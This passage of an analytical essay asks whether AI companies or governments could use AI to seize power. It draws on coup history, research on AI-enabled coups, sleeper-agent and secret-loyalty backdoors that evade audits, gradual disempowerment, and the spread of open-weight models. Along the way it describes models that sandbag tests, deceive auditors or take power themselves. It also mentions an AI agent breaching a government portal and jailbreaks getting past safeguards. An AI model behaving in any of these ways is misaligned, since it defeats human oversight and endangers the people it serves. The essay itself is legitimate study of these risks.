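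**Force.** No AI company has an army. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the phase-out. But even a wartime president can't use force against a company as he likes. Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back in June.

So the US government is stronger than any American AI developer if its agencies act together and within the law. In 2026 they often didn't act together. The Pentagon called Anthropic a risk, while the Commerce Secretary said he trusted it and the NSA was using Anthropic's best model. The argument is much weaker for the many governments that have no frontier developer under their jurisdiction.

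The four questions about private sovereigns therefore have different answers depending on who is asking.

| Who faces the developer | Can it act alone? | Bearable exit? | Independent appeal? | Can they compel it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A casual user | Yes | Yes, in minutes | Courts in theory | No |
| A firm built around one model | Mostly, within its contract | Only over months | Courts, slowly | Only to keep its contract |
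| The Pentagon | It can refuse new terms, but can't switch off a delivered model | Yes, in about six months | Courts | Yes |
| The Australian government | Yes | From a contract, yes; from a stray agent, no | Its own courts | Partly |

AI developers today meet the first condition for sovereignty with most of their customers, who use hosted models. They meet the second only with customers who have built heavily around one model. They nearly meet the third, because few users could afford to contest a developer's decision in court. They clearly fail the fourth in the United States, where Anthropic had to shut down its best products in an evening.

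By this test, no AI developer is a private technological sovereign at home, though some are perhaps halfway there abroad. But users can still lose access to an AI system through decisions they have no say in. A translator in Lisbon who relied on Fable lost it on June 12 because of a decision made in Washington, where she had no vote, and carried out in San Francisco, where she had no appeal.

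## Could control of AI let a company or a government seize power?

No AI developer rules anyone in the United States, mainly because the government can compel any developer on its territory to obey. But a government needs soldiers, officials and workers to carry out its orders, and so does anyone who wants to overthrow it. If AI could do these people's jobs, whoever controlled the AI might no longer need their consent.

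### Why coups have needed people

In March 1920 a right-wing militia marched into Berlin and its allies declared Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant, chancellor of Germany. The army wouldn't fire on the militia, so the elected government fled. The government's supporters called a general strike, which stopped trains and power plants. Many officials ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and he gave up after four days.

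In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but the soldiers held back. A commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber, which he didn't do. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon the following April, gave some of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders halfheartedly.

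An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI instead of human supporters. The term covers both attempts to unseat a leader and power grabs by leaders already in office. Political scientists often define a coup more narrowly, as an illegal attempt by soldiers or other insiders to unseat whoever holds power, which excludes a president like Yoon who already holds it.

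*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies research on coups to AI, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's account of coups as coordination problems. Officers decide whether to obey partly by guessing what other officers will do, so a plotter tries to look like the winner. The LessWrong post *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* adds that autocrats guard against coups by setting armed forces against one another, whereas democracies rely more on legitimacy, professional norms and having many officials who can refuse. All of these defenses depend on the plotter needing many people, but an obedient machine would follow orders without having to guess what others will do.

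### Workforces that obey one leader

*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the best-known case that AI could remove this obstacle. Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of very advanced AI, published the report. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that beats the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that can also control robots. No such AI existed when the report came out, and no army today can replace its infantry with robots.

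The report identifies three risk factors, and the simplest is an AI workforce that openly obeys one person. A leader has to earn and keep people's loyalty, but a developer could train loyalty into software. Such a workforce could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a developer replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some staff want ethical limits as well, but managers say those would slow the work. In another, an army rushes to deploy robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority if they conflict.

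Writing a better rule is hard because leaders have legitimate authority. A robot soldier would be useless in a war if it refused every order of doubtful legality, but if it accepted its commander's word on what is legal, the commander could use it in a coup. In a constitutional crisis, even judges and lawmakers may disagree about which orders are legal.

An AI workforce would also make a coup harder to undo. The strikers defeated Kapp because nobody else could run the trains. A ruler with enough AI workers could keep the trains moving and then replace the coup's human supporters. *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the problem by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, predicts that such power would reinforce itself because rulers would use their AI to protect it.

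### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve one person or group. The model would do its ordinary job well while covertly working for them. Forethought thinks the person most likely to do this is the head of an AI company whose engineers are already obedient AI systems. In its scenario, the executive orders those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, each generation passes the loyalty on to its successor, and the company eventually sells one of these models to the army.

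Researchers have already trained AI models to have simple hidden behaviors. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) presented the first test models with secret loyalties, in three sizes. The researchers tried to detect these loyalties with black-box audits, in which an auditor can question a model but can't look inside it. The audits mostly failed. Auditors did better when they knew whom the model served, but still missed most cases.

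A model's hidden loyalty is hard to detect. If the model reveals it in one conversation out of a million, an auditor who tries 10,000 ordinary conversations has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. If the auditor knows the beneficiary's name, they can go straight to conversations about that person.

Checking the training data worked much better, and reliably found the samples that had made the models loyal. This is encouraging if the culprit is an outsider or a junior employee, but it helps less against a chief executive, who may decide which data the auditor sees.

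*AI Integrity* (2026) ranks sophisticated secret loyalties among the harder attacks on AI models because they require access from inside the developer. Executives have that access, and the paper says they may face unprecedented temptation if capabilities suddenly jump. As one precedent, it cites Volkswagen, which sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The deception went on for years, until outside researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen needed engineers who knew about the software and could have exposed it, but an executive with AI engineers might not need human ones.

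### Exclusive access

The remaining risk factor in Forethought's report is that a few people could have far better AI than everyone else. If everyone had the same AI, would-be rulers could keep one another in check. But training costs are rising, so fewer companies can compete, and a government might merge the leading projects for security.

Access to the strongest models could narrow inside a company too. Today many employees use them for research. If AI took over that research, only a few executives might still have a reason to use the models, and they could claim that safety required keeping everyone else out. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level AI, provided each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. A model with a secret loyalty could also deliberately do badly on tests, so that outsiders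 wouldn't know how capable it was.

The report predicted that developers would hold back their best hacking tools for safety reasons, and a year later Anthropic did so with Mythos. This is a mild example, since Anthropic announced the model and shared it with many organizations. But the reason for restricting Mythos would apply even more strongly to a more dangerous model.

### From control of AI to control of a country

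Each risk factor can make the others worse. An openly obedient workforce can build secret loyalties, and an executive with exclusive access to the best AI can hide them from weaker auditors. The report describes four ways to turn these advantages into military force:

| Route | Who might take it | What the army must already have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering military AI that puts one person above the law | A head of state or senior officer | Widely deployed autonomous weapons |
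| Activating a secret loyalty in military AI | Most likely the head of an AI project | The same, after audits missed the loyalty |
| Hacking military AI | Anyone with far better hacking tools than the defenders | The same, with enough undiscovered flaws |
| Secretly building a private force | Most likely the head of an AI project | Nothing |

The plotter wouldn't need control of the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

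A fictional scenario in the report combines all three risk factors. In 2030, Dr. Nathan Reeves runs the only American AI project and gradually replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, so he makes every new system secretly loyal to him. Nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect this. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves's robots surround the White House. He may sincerely believe he is preventing a war, but civic republicans would say that the country now has a master, even if he is a kind one.

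A leader could also seize power without robots. AI could help a president watch opponents, target propaganda, find weak points in the constitution, and then remove the checks on the office one at a time. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes this gradual consolidation as probably more plausible than a coup. Unlike a coup, it does not require soldiers to choose a side in a single night.

### How a short lead could become a large one

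Frontier developers now watch one another closely and copy quickly. Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* why this might not last. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years, but if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same few months will mean a much larger lead in capability.

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them *L* months behind, and capability doubles every *d* months. The leader's advantage is then

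*R* = 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>.

If capability doubles every six months, a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2. If it doubles every month, the same lead equals six doublings, or a factor of 64.

| Lead | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 64 |

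These figures are only illustrations, because capability has no agreed unit. If it meant the number of equally good AI researchers a company could run, 64 times as many wouldn't make 64 times as many discoveries, since some would duplicate one another's work or wait for the same chips. The follower also reaches the leader's present level six months later, however fast both are improving. The importance of a six-month lead therefore depends on how much the leader can do in that time that a rival or a government can't undo afterwards.

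There is some evidence that research has sped up. Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes this passage but advises readers to ignore what the companies say about risk, since they keep releasing stronger models. Even if Amodei is right, progress can speed up without doubling every month.

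Cotra sees two dangers if one company pulls far ahead in AI. The company might sell its AI to the police and the army, which would have nothing else good enough to protect them from it. If the AI were loyal to the chief executive, it would be as though double agents staffed the government. Alternatively, the company might keep its best AI to itself and use it to design weapons that could threaten the US military. Among other remedies, Cotra proposes training models to obey the law rather than the company. A reader called Linch replied that partial or full nationalization was more likely, with the president's officials deciding what frontier AI is loyal to.

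### Four reasons a plot might fail

**Rivals may stay close.** Employees change jobs, researchers publish and spies steal, so a follower may not need to repeat all of the leader's work. But if capability doubled every month, a rival just one month behind would be half as capable as the leader. Close rivals also offer little protection against a head of state. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* points out that automation shifts power even when no developer has a big lead. For example, a president with obedient robot soldiers wouldn't need better robots than China's to take over the United States.

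Physical force is slow to build, because even a superhuman designer needs factories, materials and time for tests. Ukraine made more than two million drones in 2024, but it took hundreds of manufacturers and a wartime budget, and nobody could have hidden it. Forethought cites an estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from about $18 an hour to below $1, which would make factories cheaper to staff, though someone would have to build the robots first. Its stronger reply is that a plotter could take over weapons the army has already bought. The time needed to build weapons therefore looks like a good objection for now, but it will get weaker as armies automate.

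Institutions can also react. In June 2026, US officials forced Anthropic to take its best models offline within hours. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power doesn't by itself lead to permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it must explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. For a company, Forethought's explanation is secrecy, because officials can't respond to a capability they don't know about. If the plotter is a president, the officials who would have to respond work for the president. A court can declare an order illegal, but it relies on others to enforce the ruling.

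The last problem for plotters is that the AI might not obey them. They need a model that will deceive everyone else but stay honest with them, and developers can't yet guarantee much simpler behavior. An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal, for example, and nobody suggests that the company wanted it to. Plotters who noticed such behavior would probably be deterred. But Forethought points out that a model could hide its real aims, help with the coup and then take power itself, which would leave everyone else no better off.

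Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025) show in *AI-enabled coups*, a shorter post about the report, that the two dangers are similar. In both, people build superhuman AI, which seizes power for itself or for the small group that controls it. They add that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI.

### An estimate of 23 percent

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), the pseudonymous nonplus estimated about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. Heads of government take part in more than half of these cases. The most likely cases are that an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or that an elected leader joins forces with one of the top AI companies. Cases involving only AI company leaders add up to about 8 percent.

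The 23 percent estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who sees a 60 percent chance that both assumptions are true would estimate the risk at 0.6 × 23, or about 14 percent, plus whatever risk remains if either is false.

The numbers are the judgment of one person, nonplus, who says that the ranges are wide and that they mix gut estimates with a simple model, which itself takes gut estimates as inputs. Forethought's newsletter also carried the post, so the post's agreement with Forethought's report isn't independent evidence. Another LessWrong post, *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, puts the probability of stable autocracy as the default outcome above 50 percent, and presents a simulation in which the chance to intervene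 ends around 2027. Its author expects to be wrong in specific ways. The two estimates also cover different outcomes, since an autocracy can have far more than 25 people in charge.

The comparison between companies and governments is more useful than the total. nonplus rates company leaders as the smaller danger, largely because their own government can notice that a company is gaining too much power and step in.

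### What a weaker state would change

If a company's own government is the main obstacle to its taking over, using AI to weaken that government makes the company more dangerous. However, most of the estimated risk of a takeover involves heads of government, so weakening them could reduce the total risk.

A made-up example shows how far the other risks would have to fall to offset a higher risk from companies. Suppose the 8 percent risk from companies reflects a government that would stop three out of four company takeovers. If a weaker government would stop only half, that risk would double to 16 percent. The other routes add up to about 15 percent, so weakening the state would have to cut their risk by more than half to keep the total from rising.

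Reducing state power in a single country probably couldn't prevent a seizure of power. Weakening the US government does nothing to stop a foreign autocracy from overtaking the democracies, and might make it easier. The other main route is an alliance between a democratic leader and an AI company, which Bremmer feared when he described technology companies and the state as merging. That risk depends less on how strong the state is than on whether anyone else inside it can refuse to cooperate.

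To stop a company from seizing power, a government needs what Mann calls infrastructural power, including officials who understand AI and can find out what is running in a data center. A president who wants to rule alone needs what he calls despotic power, the freedom to act without the agreement of lawmakers or judges. A country could try to limit despotic power while keeping infrastructural power. Cutting the government's technical staff would do the opposite, because it would make companies harder to watch and leave the president's authority intact. But AI makes the two kinds of power harder to separate, because an AI workforce that lets a government enforce any rule could also let its leader do without everyone who might object.

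Libertarians can reasonably reply that a state that never built a robot army would leave plotters much less to seize, since three of the four military routes require the army to have deployed autonomous weapons. But that state would also have less to defend itself with if a company secretly built its own force or another country attacked with robots.

### Losing power without a plot

People could lose control of both companies and governments even if nobody tried to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that economies and states can't function without human work, which forces them to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. This dependence is easy to overlook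 because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

AI could weaken people's economic power as both workers and consumers. Consumers account for around 70 percent of US spending, and about 60 percent of US national income pays for labor, so most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. If AI did the work more cheaply, workers would earn less and so have less to spend. A company whose managers checked every AI decision would lose business to one whose managers didn't. Students would have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI was about to master, and employers would have less reason to train them, so AI would replace human workers faster.

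AI might also make governments less dependent on their citizens. A government funded by income tax needs citizens who earn money, which gives it a reason to listen to them. If it were funded mainly by taxes on AI companies, it would have less reason to listen, and it could use AI for the work that officials and police do now. Companies could spend their growing profits lobbying for rules that let them replace more people, so citizens might not be able to use political power to make up for their lost economic power.

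Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In the milder one, people stay rich, perhaps through dividends or a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until humans struggle to afford necessities. The paper concludes that aligning each AI system with its designer's wishes wouldn't be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

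*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. The criticism is reasonable, since wars, shortages or new laws have more time to interrupt a long process. A slow process also gives voters time to notice. Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing may not help if any company or country that holds back falls behind those that don't.

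Oil states are the closest test, because they too can fund themselves without taxing many workers. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* notes that they usually have a poor political record. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy with strong unions when it struck oil in 1969, and its citizens kept control of the money. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to teach children and staff the army, and most of the country's income still went to people who could vote and go on strike.

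## Does spreading AI widely stop power from concentrating?

Norway's citizens kept control of their oil money partly because their government still needed them. If AI makes governments and companies need people less, people might still keep them in check with powerful AI of their own. That would require diffusion, which means that a technology, and the ability to run and change it, spreads beyond its first owner.

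### Buterin's "Balance of power"

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, argued for diffusion in his December 2025 essay "Balance of power". He writes that people reasonably fear big government, big business and mobs, but also want what governments, companies and civil society produce. He worries that the old limits on size are disappearing.

With economies of scale, an organization with twice its rival's resources can make more than twice the progress, and so start the next year even further ahead. If nothing offset this, one organization would eventually own everything. In the past, large organizations lost much of their advantage to infighting, slow communication and the cost of operating far from home. Their knowledge also leaked out as employees changed jobs, poor countries caught up by trading with rich ones, competitors took products apart, and spies stole secrets.

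Buterin thinks technology has weakened both of these forces. Automation lets a company serve the whole world with a small staff, so it has fewer people to coordinate. Companies can also sell products that spread the use of a technology without spreading control of it. A farmer who bought a tractor in 1950 could open the engine and learn how it worked, but someone who pays for a hosted model never sees the weights. Stanger (2026) argues similarly in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that running AI agents on people's own laptops doesn't shift power away from the vendor if the vendor writes the agents' permissions and can revise them.

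### How fast does a lead grow?

In Buterin's example, an organization has twice its rival's resources this year and 2.02 times as much next year, so the ratio has grown by 1 percent. If it grows by a fraction *g* every year, then after *t* years it is

*R* = 2(1 + *g*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

| Yearly growth of the ratio | Time from twofold to tenfold | Yearly cut that would keep it at twofold |
| --- | --- | --- |
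| 1% | About 160 years | 1% |
| 10% | 17 years | 9% |
| 50% | 4 years | 33% |
| 100% | 2.3 years | 50% |

The last column shows how much diffusion must reduce the ratio to return it to its starting level. At 50 percent growth, the ratio rises from 2 to 3 in a year, so rivals have to copy enough to cut it by a third.

Buterin's 2.02 is only an illustration, and the real figure for AI developers is unknown. A constant rate may also understate how fast the lead grows, because economies of scale should increase the yearly gain as the lead widens. Still, the table shows how much his argument depends on the speed of that growth. At 1 percent, ordinary job changes and imitation would probably be enough to offset the gain, and few companies stay on top for 160 years. At 50 percent, a government that took five years to act would face a leader about 15 times as large as its rival.

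### Forcing technology to spread

Buterin wants governments to require that technology and know-how spread. He approves of the EU rule requiring phones to use the same type of charging port, and of bans on noncompete agreements, which stop employees from taking what they know to a rival. California already refuses to enforce most such agreements, which may help explain why the AI developers based there stay so close in capability. He also suggests taxing products more heavily the more proprietary they are, with no tax on a company that publishes its technology for anyone to use.

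Another of his remedies is adversarial interoperability, a term from the writer Cory Doctorow. It means making a product that works with another company's product without that company's permission, as makers of ad blockers and cheap printer ink do. An AI agent could read a social network for a user and show her only what she wants to see. The company that runs the network might sue, as Amazon sued Perplexity over its shopping agent.

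Spreading AI widely could also give many people dangerous tools, and the public might then accept a single strong authority to keep them safe. Buterin's answer is d/acc, or defensive acceleration, which he proposed in 2023 (the *d* can also stand for decentralized or democratic). It means speeding up technologies that favor defense over attack, such as vaccines, air filtration and more secure software, and making them available to everyone. People who can protect themselves have less need for Nozick's dominant protection agency. Buterin also asks builders to limit their own power, and cites Lido as a large project that has done so.

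### How far behind are open-weight models?

The most direct way to spread control of a model is to publish its weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match the best publicly available closed models. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

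The gap between open models and the frontier depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, while Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) looks at how long a task models can finish. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* both test hacking skills. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

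| Measure | Source | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall score, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months (Chinese), 6 months (American) |
| Overall index, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks, 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks, undated | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
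| Private benchmarks, undated | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that some open models do better on familiar tests than on new work. These figures also exclude anything developers have not released.

Mozilla calculates that a lag of 4.4 months lets closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long, which is close to Buterin's twofold lead. So far the lead doesn't seem to be growing rapidly. According to Raschka, several flagship open-weight models released since 2024 were two to six months behind at launch. But as Cotra argued, the same lag would give closed models a much larger lead if progress sped up.

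Open models' price advantage is less secure. In September, Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, reported that the best open model was three points behind the best closed one and cost 60 percent as much. A month later, Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) found that an open model was the best buy at only 3 percent of price points, down from 41 percent in June.

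Open models are also only partly open. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases provided the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Users can change these models, but they can't rebuild them or search the training data for signs of a secret loyalty.

### Why the free models might stop

Many of the best open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and nothing obliges them to keep releasing weights. According to Epoch AI's data, Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen 3.6 Plus in the spring of 2026. Meta also withheld the weights of Muse Spark, although its earlier Llama models had been among the best-known open ones. Others have moved the opposite way, including Amazon, which published Ergo's weights on December 1.

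A company that publishes its weights lets competitors sell access to its model, which makes it harder to pay for the next one. Many of these companies are already short of chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Smaller companies can catch up partly by training their models on a stronger model's answers, called distillation, but the stronger model's developer can try to block them.

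Governments could also forbid developers to publish model weights. Mozilla reports that the US government debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban wouldn't erase existing copies, but they would fall further behind newer models every month.

### Training a model over the internet

People who don't want to wait for a company to give them a model could try to train one together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this community training from a large company linking several of its own data centers. The company still has full control of the model, so only community training spreads control.

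The main technical obstacle to decentralized training is slow connections, because chips normally exchange updates after every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 this way over home internet would take 5,000 years. Newer methods let each participant work alone for a while and then send a compressed update.

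*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run at the time. Participants exchanged updates every 30 training steps and compressed them more than 146-fold. Anyone could join without permission, and a validator checked whether each contribution improved the model. The resulting 72-billion-parameter model was about as good as a similar-sized model Meta released in 2023.

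To take part, "anyone" needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost far more than a household can afford. The participants also exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's cloud storage, which made one company a potential chokepoint. *Agora* (2026), by the company Pluralis Research, comes closer to the ideal. Over 40 days, 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters at 63 percent of a data center's efficiency.

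These runs are still tiny. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For Covenant-72B, that is

6 × (7.2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations,

or about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model. Community runs have grown about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier runs, and Epoch AI calculates that they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. It doubts that they will, because somebody has to supply the chips. The largest volunteer computing project ever, Folding@home, had enough power at its peak to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. Bitcoin's network cost about $30 billion to build, enough for a frontier run, but bitcoin pays its miners. It's unclear who would pay people to train a model that everyone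 can copy.

### Portability, antitrust and public computers

Stanger wants people to be able to take their history with an AI system to another provider, as they can take a phone number to a new carrier. European law already lets people get a machine-readable copy of the data they gave a company, but this right doesn't cover what the company inferred about them. Portability would greatly help the bookkeeper with forty clients, because most of her $5,000 switching cost comes from the time needed to rebuild records and permissions, but it wouldn't change who trains the models she can switch to.

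Antitrust law can restrain the companies themselves, but it works slowly. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. In September 2025 a judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors and barred it from exclusive deals for its search engine and its Gemini chatbot. Buterin wants this kind of mandated diffusion, but the order took almost five years, even before appeals. A court could also break up an AI developer, but each new company would have fewer chips, and the same economies of scale could soon put one of them far ahead.

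Publicly or charitably funded computing would give people another source of models. In September 2026, a project called Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters, publishing its code, experiments and logs as it went. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls it the largest training run ever done so openly. By the same rule of thumb, counting only the 23 billion parameters active at once, it needs about five times as much computation as Covenant-72B. But the foundation of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and his wife Lori donated the computing, so even this project depended on the goodwill of someone at a chokepoint.

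Governments could pay instead. Switzerland has trained a national model on public supercomputers. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) suggests that European countries could train a model together across many sites, because no single site has enough power. Their governments would still have to agree on how.

Stanger proposes that public libraries run small AI systems trained on local records, each with a board that can retire it. She estimates that the full system would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years, or about 2 percent of the industry's current infrastructure spending each year. That might be a low price for making AI available under local control, but it wouldn't fund a frontier developer. For anything beyond local archives, the libraries would probably run models trained by others.

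### Must developers sell what they use?

None of this applies to a model that a developer never releases. Cotra proposes that any model a developer uses internally should be available for anyone to buy. A company then couldn't spend a year speeding up its own research with a model nobody else had. Keeping several companies level would also prevent a dominant lead, but Cotra points out that this is hard to arrange and that a tighter race leaves less room for safety work.

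Cotra's rule would let more people use a model, but the developer would keep the weights. A developer could evade the rule by charging an absurd price or keeping nearly all its chips for itself. She says a third party would have to verify compliance, which means finding out what a company's own staff and AI agents are running. Customers would also need to check the models they bought for secret loyalties, since selling a model with one would spread that loyalty.

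Mythos is a difficult case for the rule. If Anthropic used Mythos internally at all, the rule would require the company to sell a powerful hacking tool to anyone who could pay. Regulators could limit sales to vetted buyers, but then whoever did the vetting would control access.

### Attackers get the models too

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reports tests of an open-weight model from Z.ai that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but didn't work on Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two other open models.

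An attack can also be cheap. Software makers often publish a security fix before most users have received it, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM-5.3 did this for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. It made web pages that could steal files from anyone who visited them with an unpatched browser. The researchers couldn't do the same with Chrome.

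Nathan Lambert, a prominent defender of open models, wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. A few weeks later came a wave of disclosed flaws and hacks that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his claim but admits to being "nervous about it". He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

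Keeping weights secret might not stop hackers from using capable models, since they could buy or steal access to hosted ones. According to AISI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organizations to invest in basic security and use AI in their defenses.

Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a website that hosts many of these models, used one to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. The article also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

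Because open models lag by months, defenders also have time to prepare. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted organizations used an early version of Mythos to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar. People should therefore want a longer lag only if they fear hackers more than a dominant company.

Buterin's d/acc could make a short lag safer, for instance by getting security fixes to users within hours. This is most promising for software, because a fix can reach millions of computers overnight. Vaccines take much longer to make and distribute, so the case for withholding a model is stronger if it could help someone build a pathogen. Even Stanger would require identity checks for the most dangerous capabilities. A hosted service can enforce those checks, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without them.

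### Who owns the chips, and who enforces the rules?

The Lisbon illustrator's model had 30 billion parameters and fit on her laptop. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion, which take up about 550 gigabytes at half a byte each, so most people who want to use it will have to rent chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States.

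Open weights still help people who rent computing power. If several cloud companies offer the same model, a customer banned by one can move to another. But a government with authority over all of these companies could order them to refuse her. She could then run a smaller model at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year.

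Mandated diffusion also needs a capable state. Officials can't tax a product for being proprietary unless they understand it, and enforcing Cotra's rule would take the infrastructural power that Mann described. Weakening the state in general would therefore also weaken its ability to open up AI companies. But a government that can force a company to publish its weights can probably also forbid it from publishing them.

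Libertarians have a good reply in the case of adversarial interoperability, which mostly needs the state to stop protecting incumbents. For example, a 1998 US law makes it illegal to break many digital locks, even on devices people own. Repealing such rules would spread control without giving officials new power, but it wouldn't make a secret model public or lower the cost of chips.

### When does dispersed power hold together?

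Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* criticizes activists who want communities to own small AI models in place of corporate ones. It asks who would count as the community, and how to stop an organized minority from taking over. This problem has already occurred in DAOs, where a few large token holders cast most of the votes. Someone would also have to pay for the chips, set technical standards and settle disputes between communities.

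The essay favors the approach of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users managed themselves. Many of these systems failed, but some lasted for centuries. In those that lasted, the people who made the rules also had to live with the results, and they noticed violations while doing their own work. They also had several overlapping ways to enforce the rules, so the system could survive if one failed. Farmers around Valencia, for instance, share water through local associations and take their disputes to a court that has met every Thursday for at least five centuries.

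The Cosmos Institute wants existing bodies to do similar work for AI. A medical board could refuse to certify practices that use unsafe tools, a malpractice insurer could charge those practices more, and a hospital's purchasing department could refuse to buy the tools. Developers would then have to satisfy many organizations they don't control.

Utah's experience shows that such checks can fail when the experts don't have the final say. Most members of the state's medical licensing board wanted to suspend the AI that renews prescriptions, but state officials overruled them. One reader of the essay also worries that professionals may call a tool unsafe because it threatens their jobs. Insurers may be better placed to judge, since they pay for injuries if they are too lax and lose customers if they are too strict.

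The Cosmos Institute concedes that these bodies, however many there are, cannot change the fact that only a few companies produce frontier AI. A hospital that rejects a model can protect its own patients, but the developer still decides what the next model will do and whether anyone else may use it.

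## What could bind AI developers without handing the power back to one ruler?

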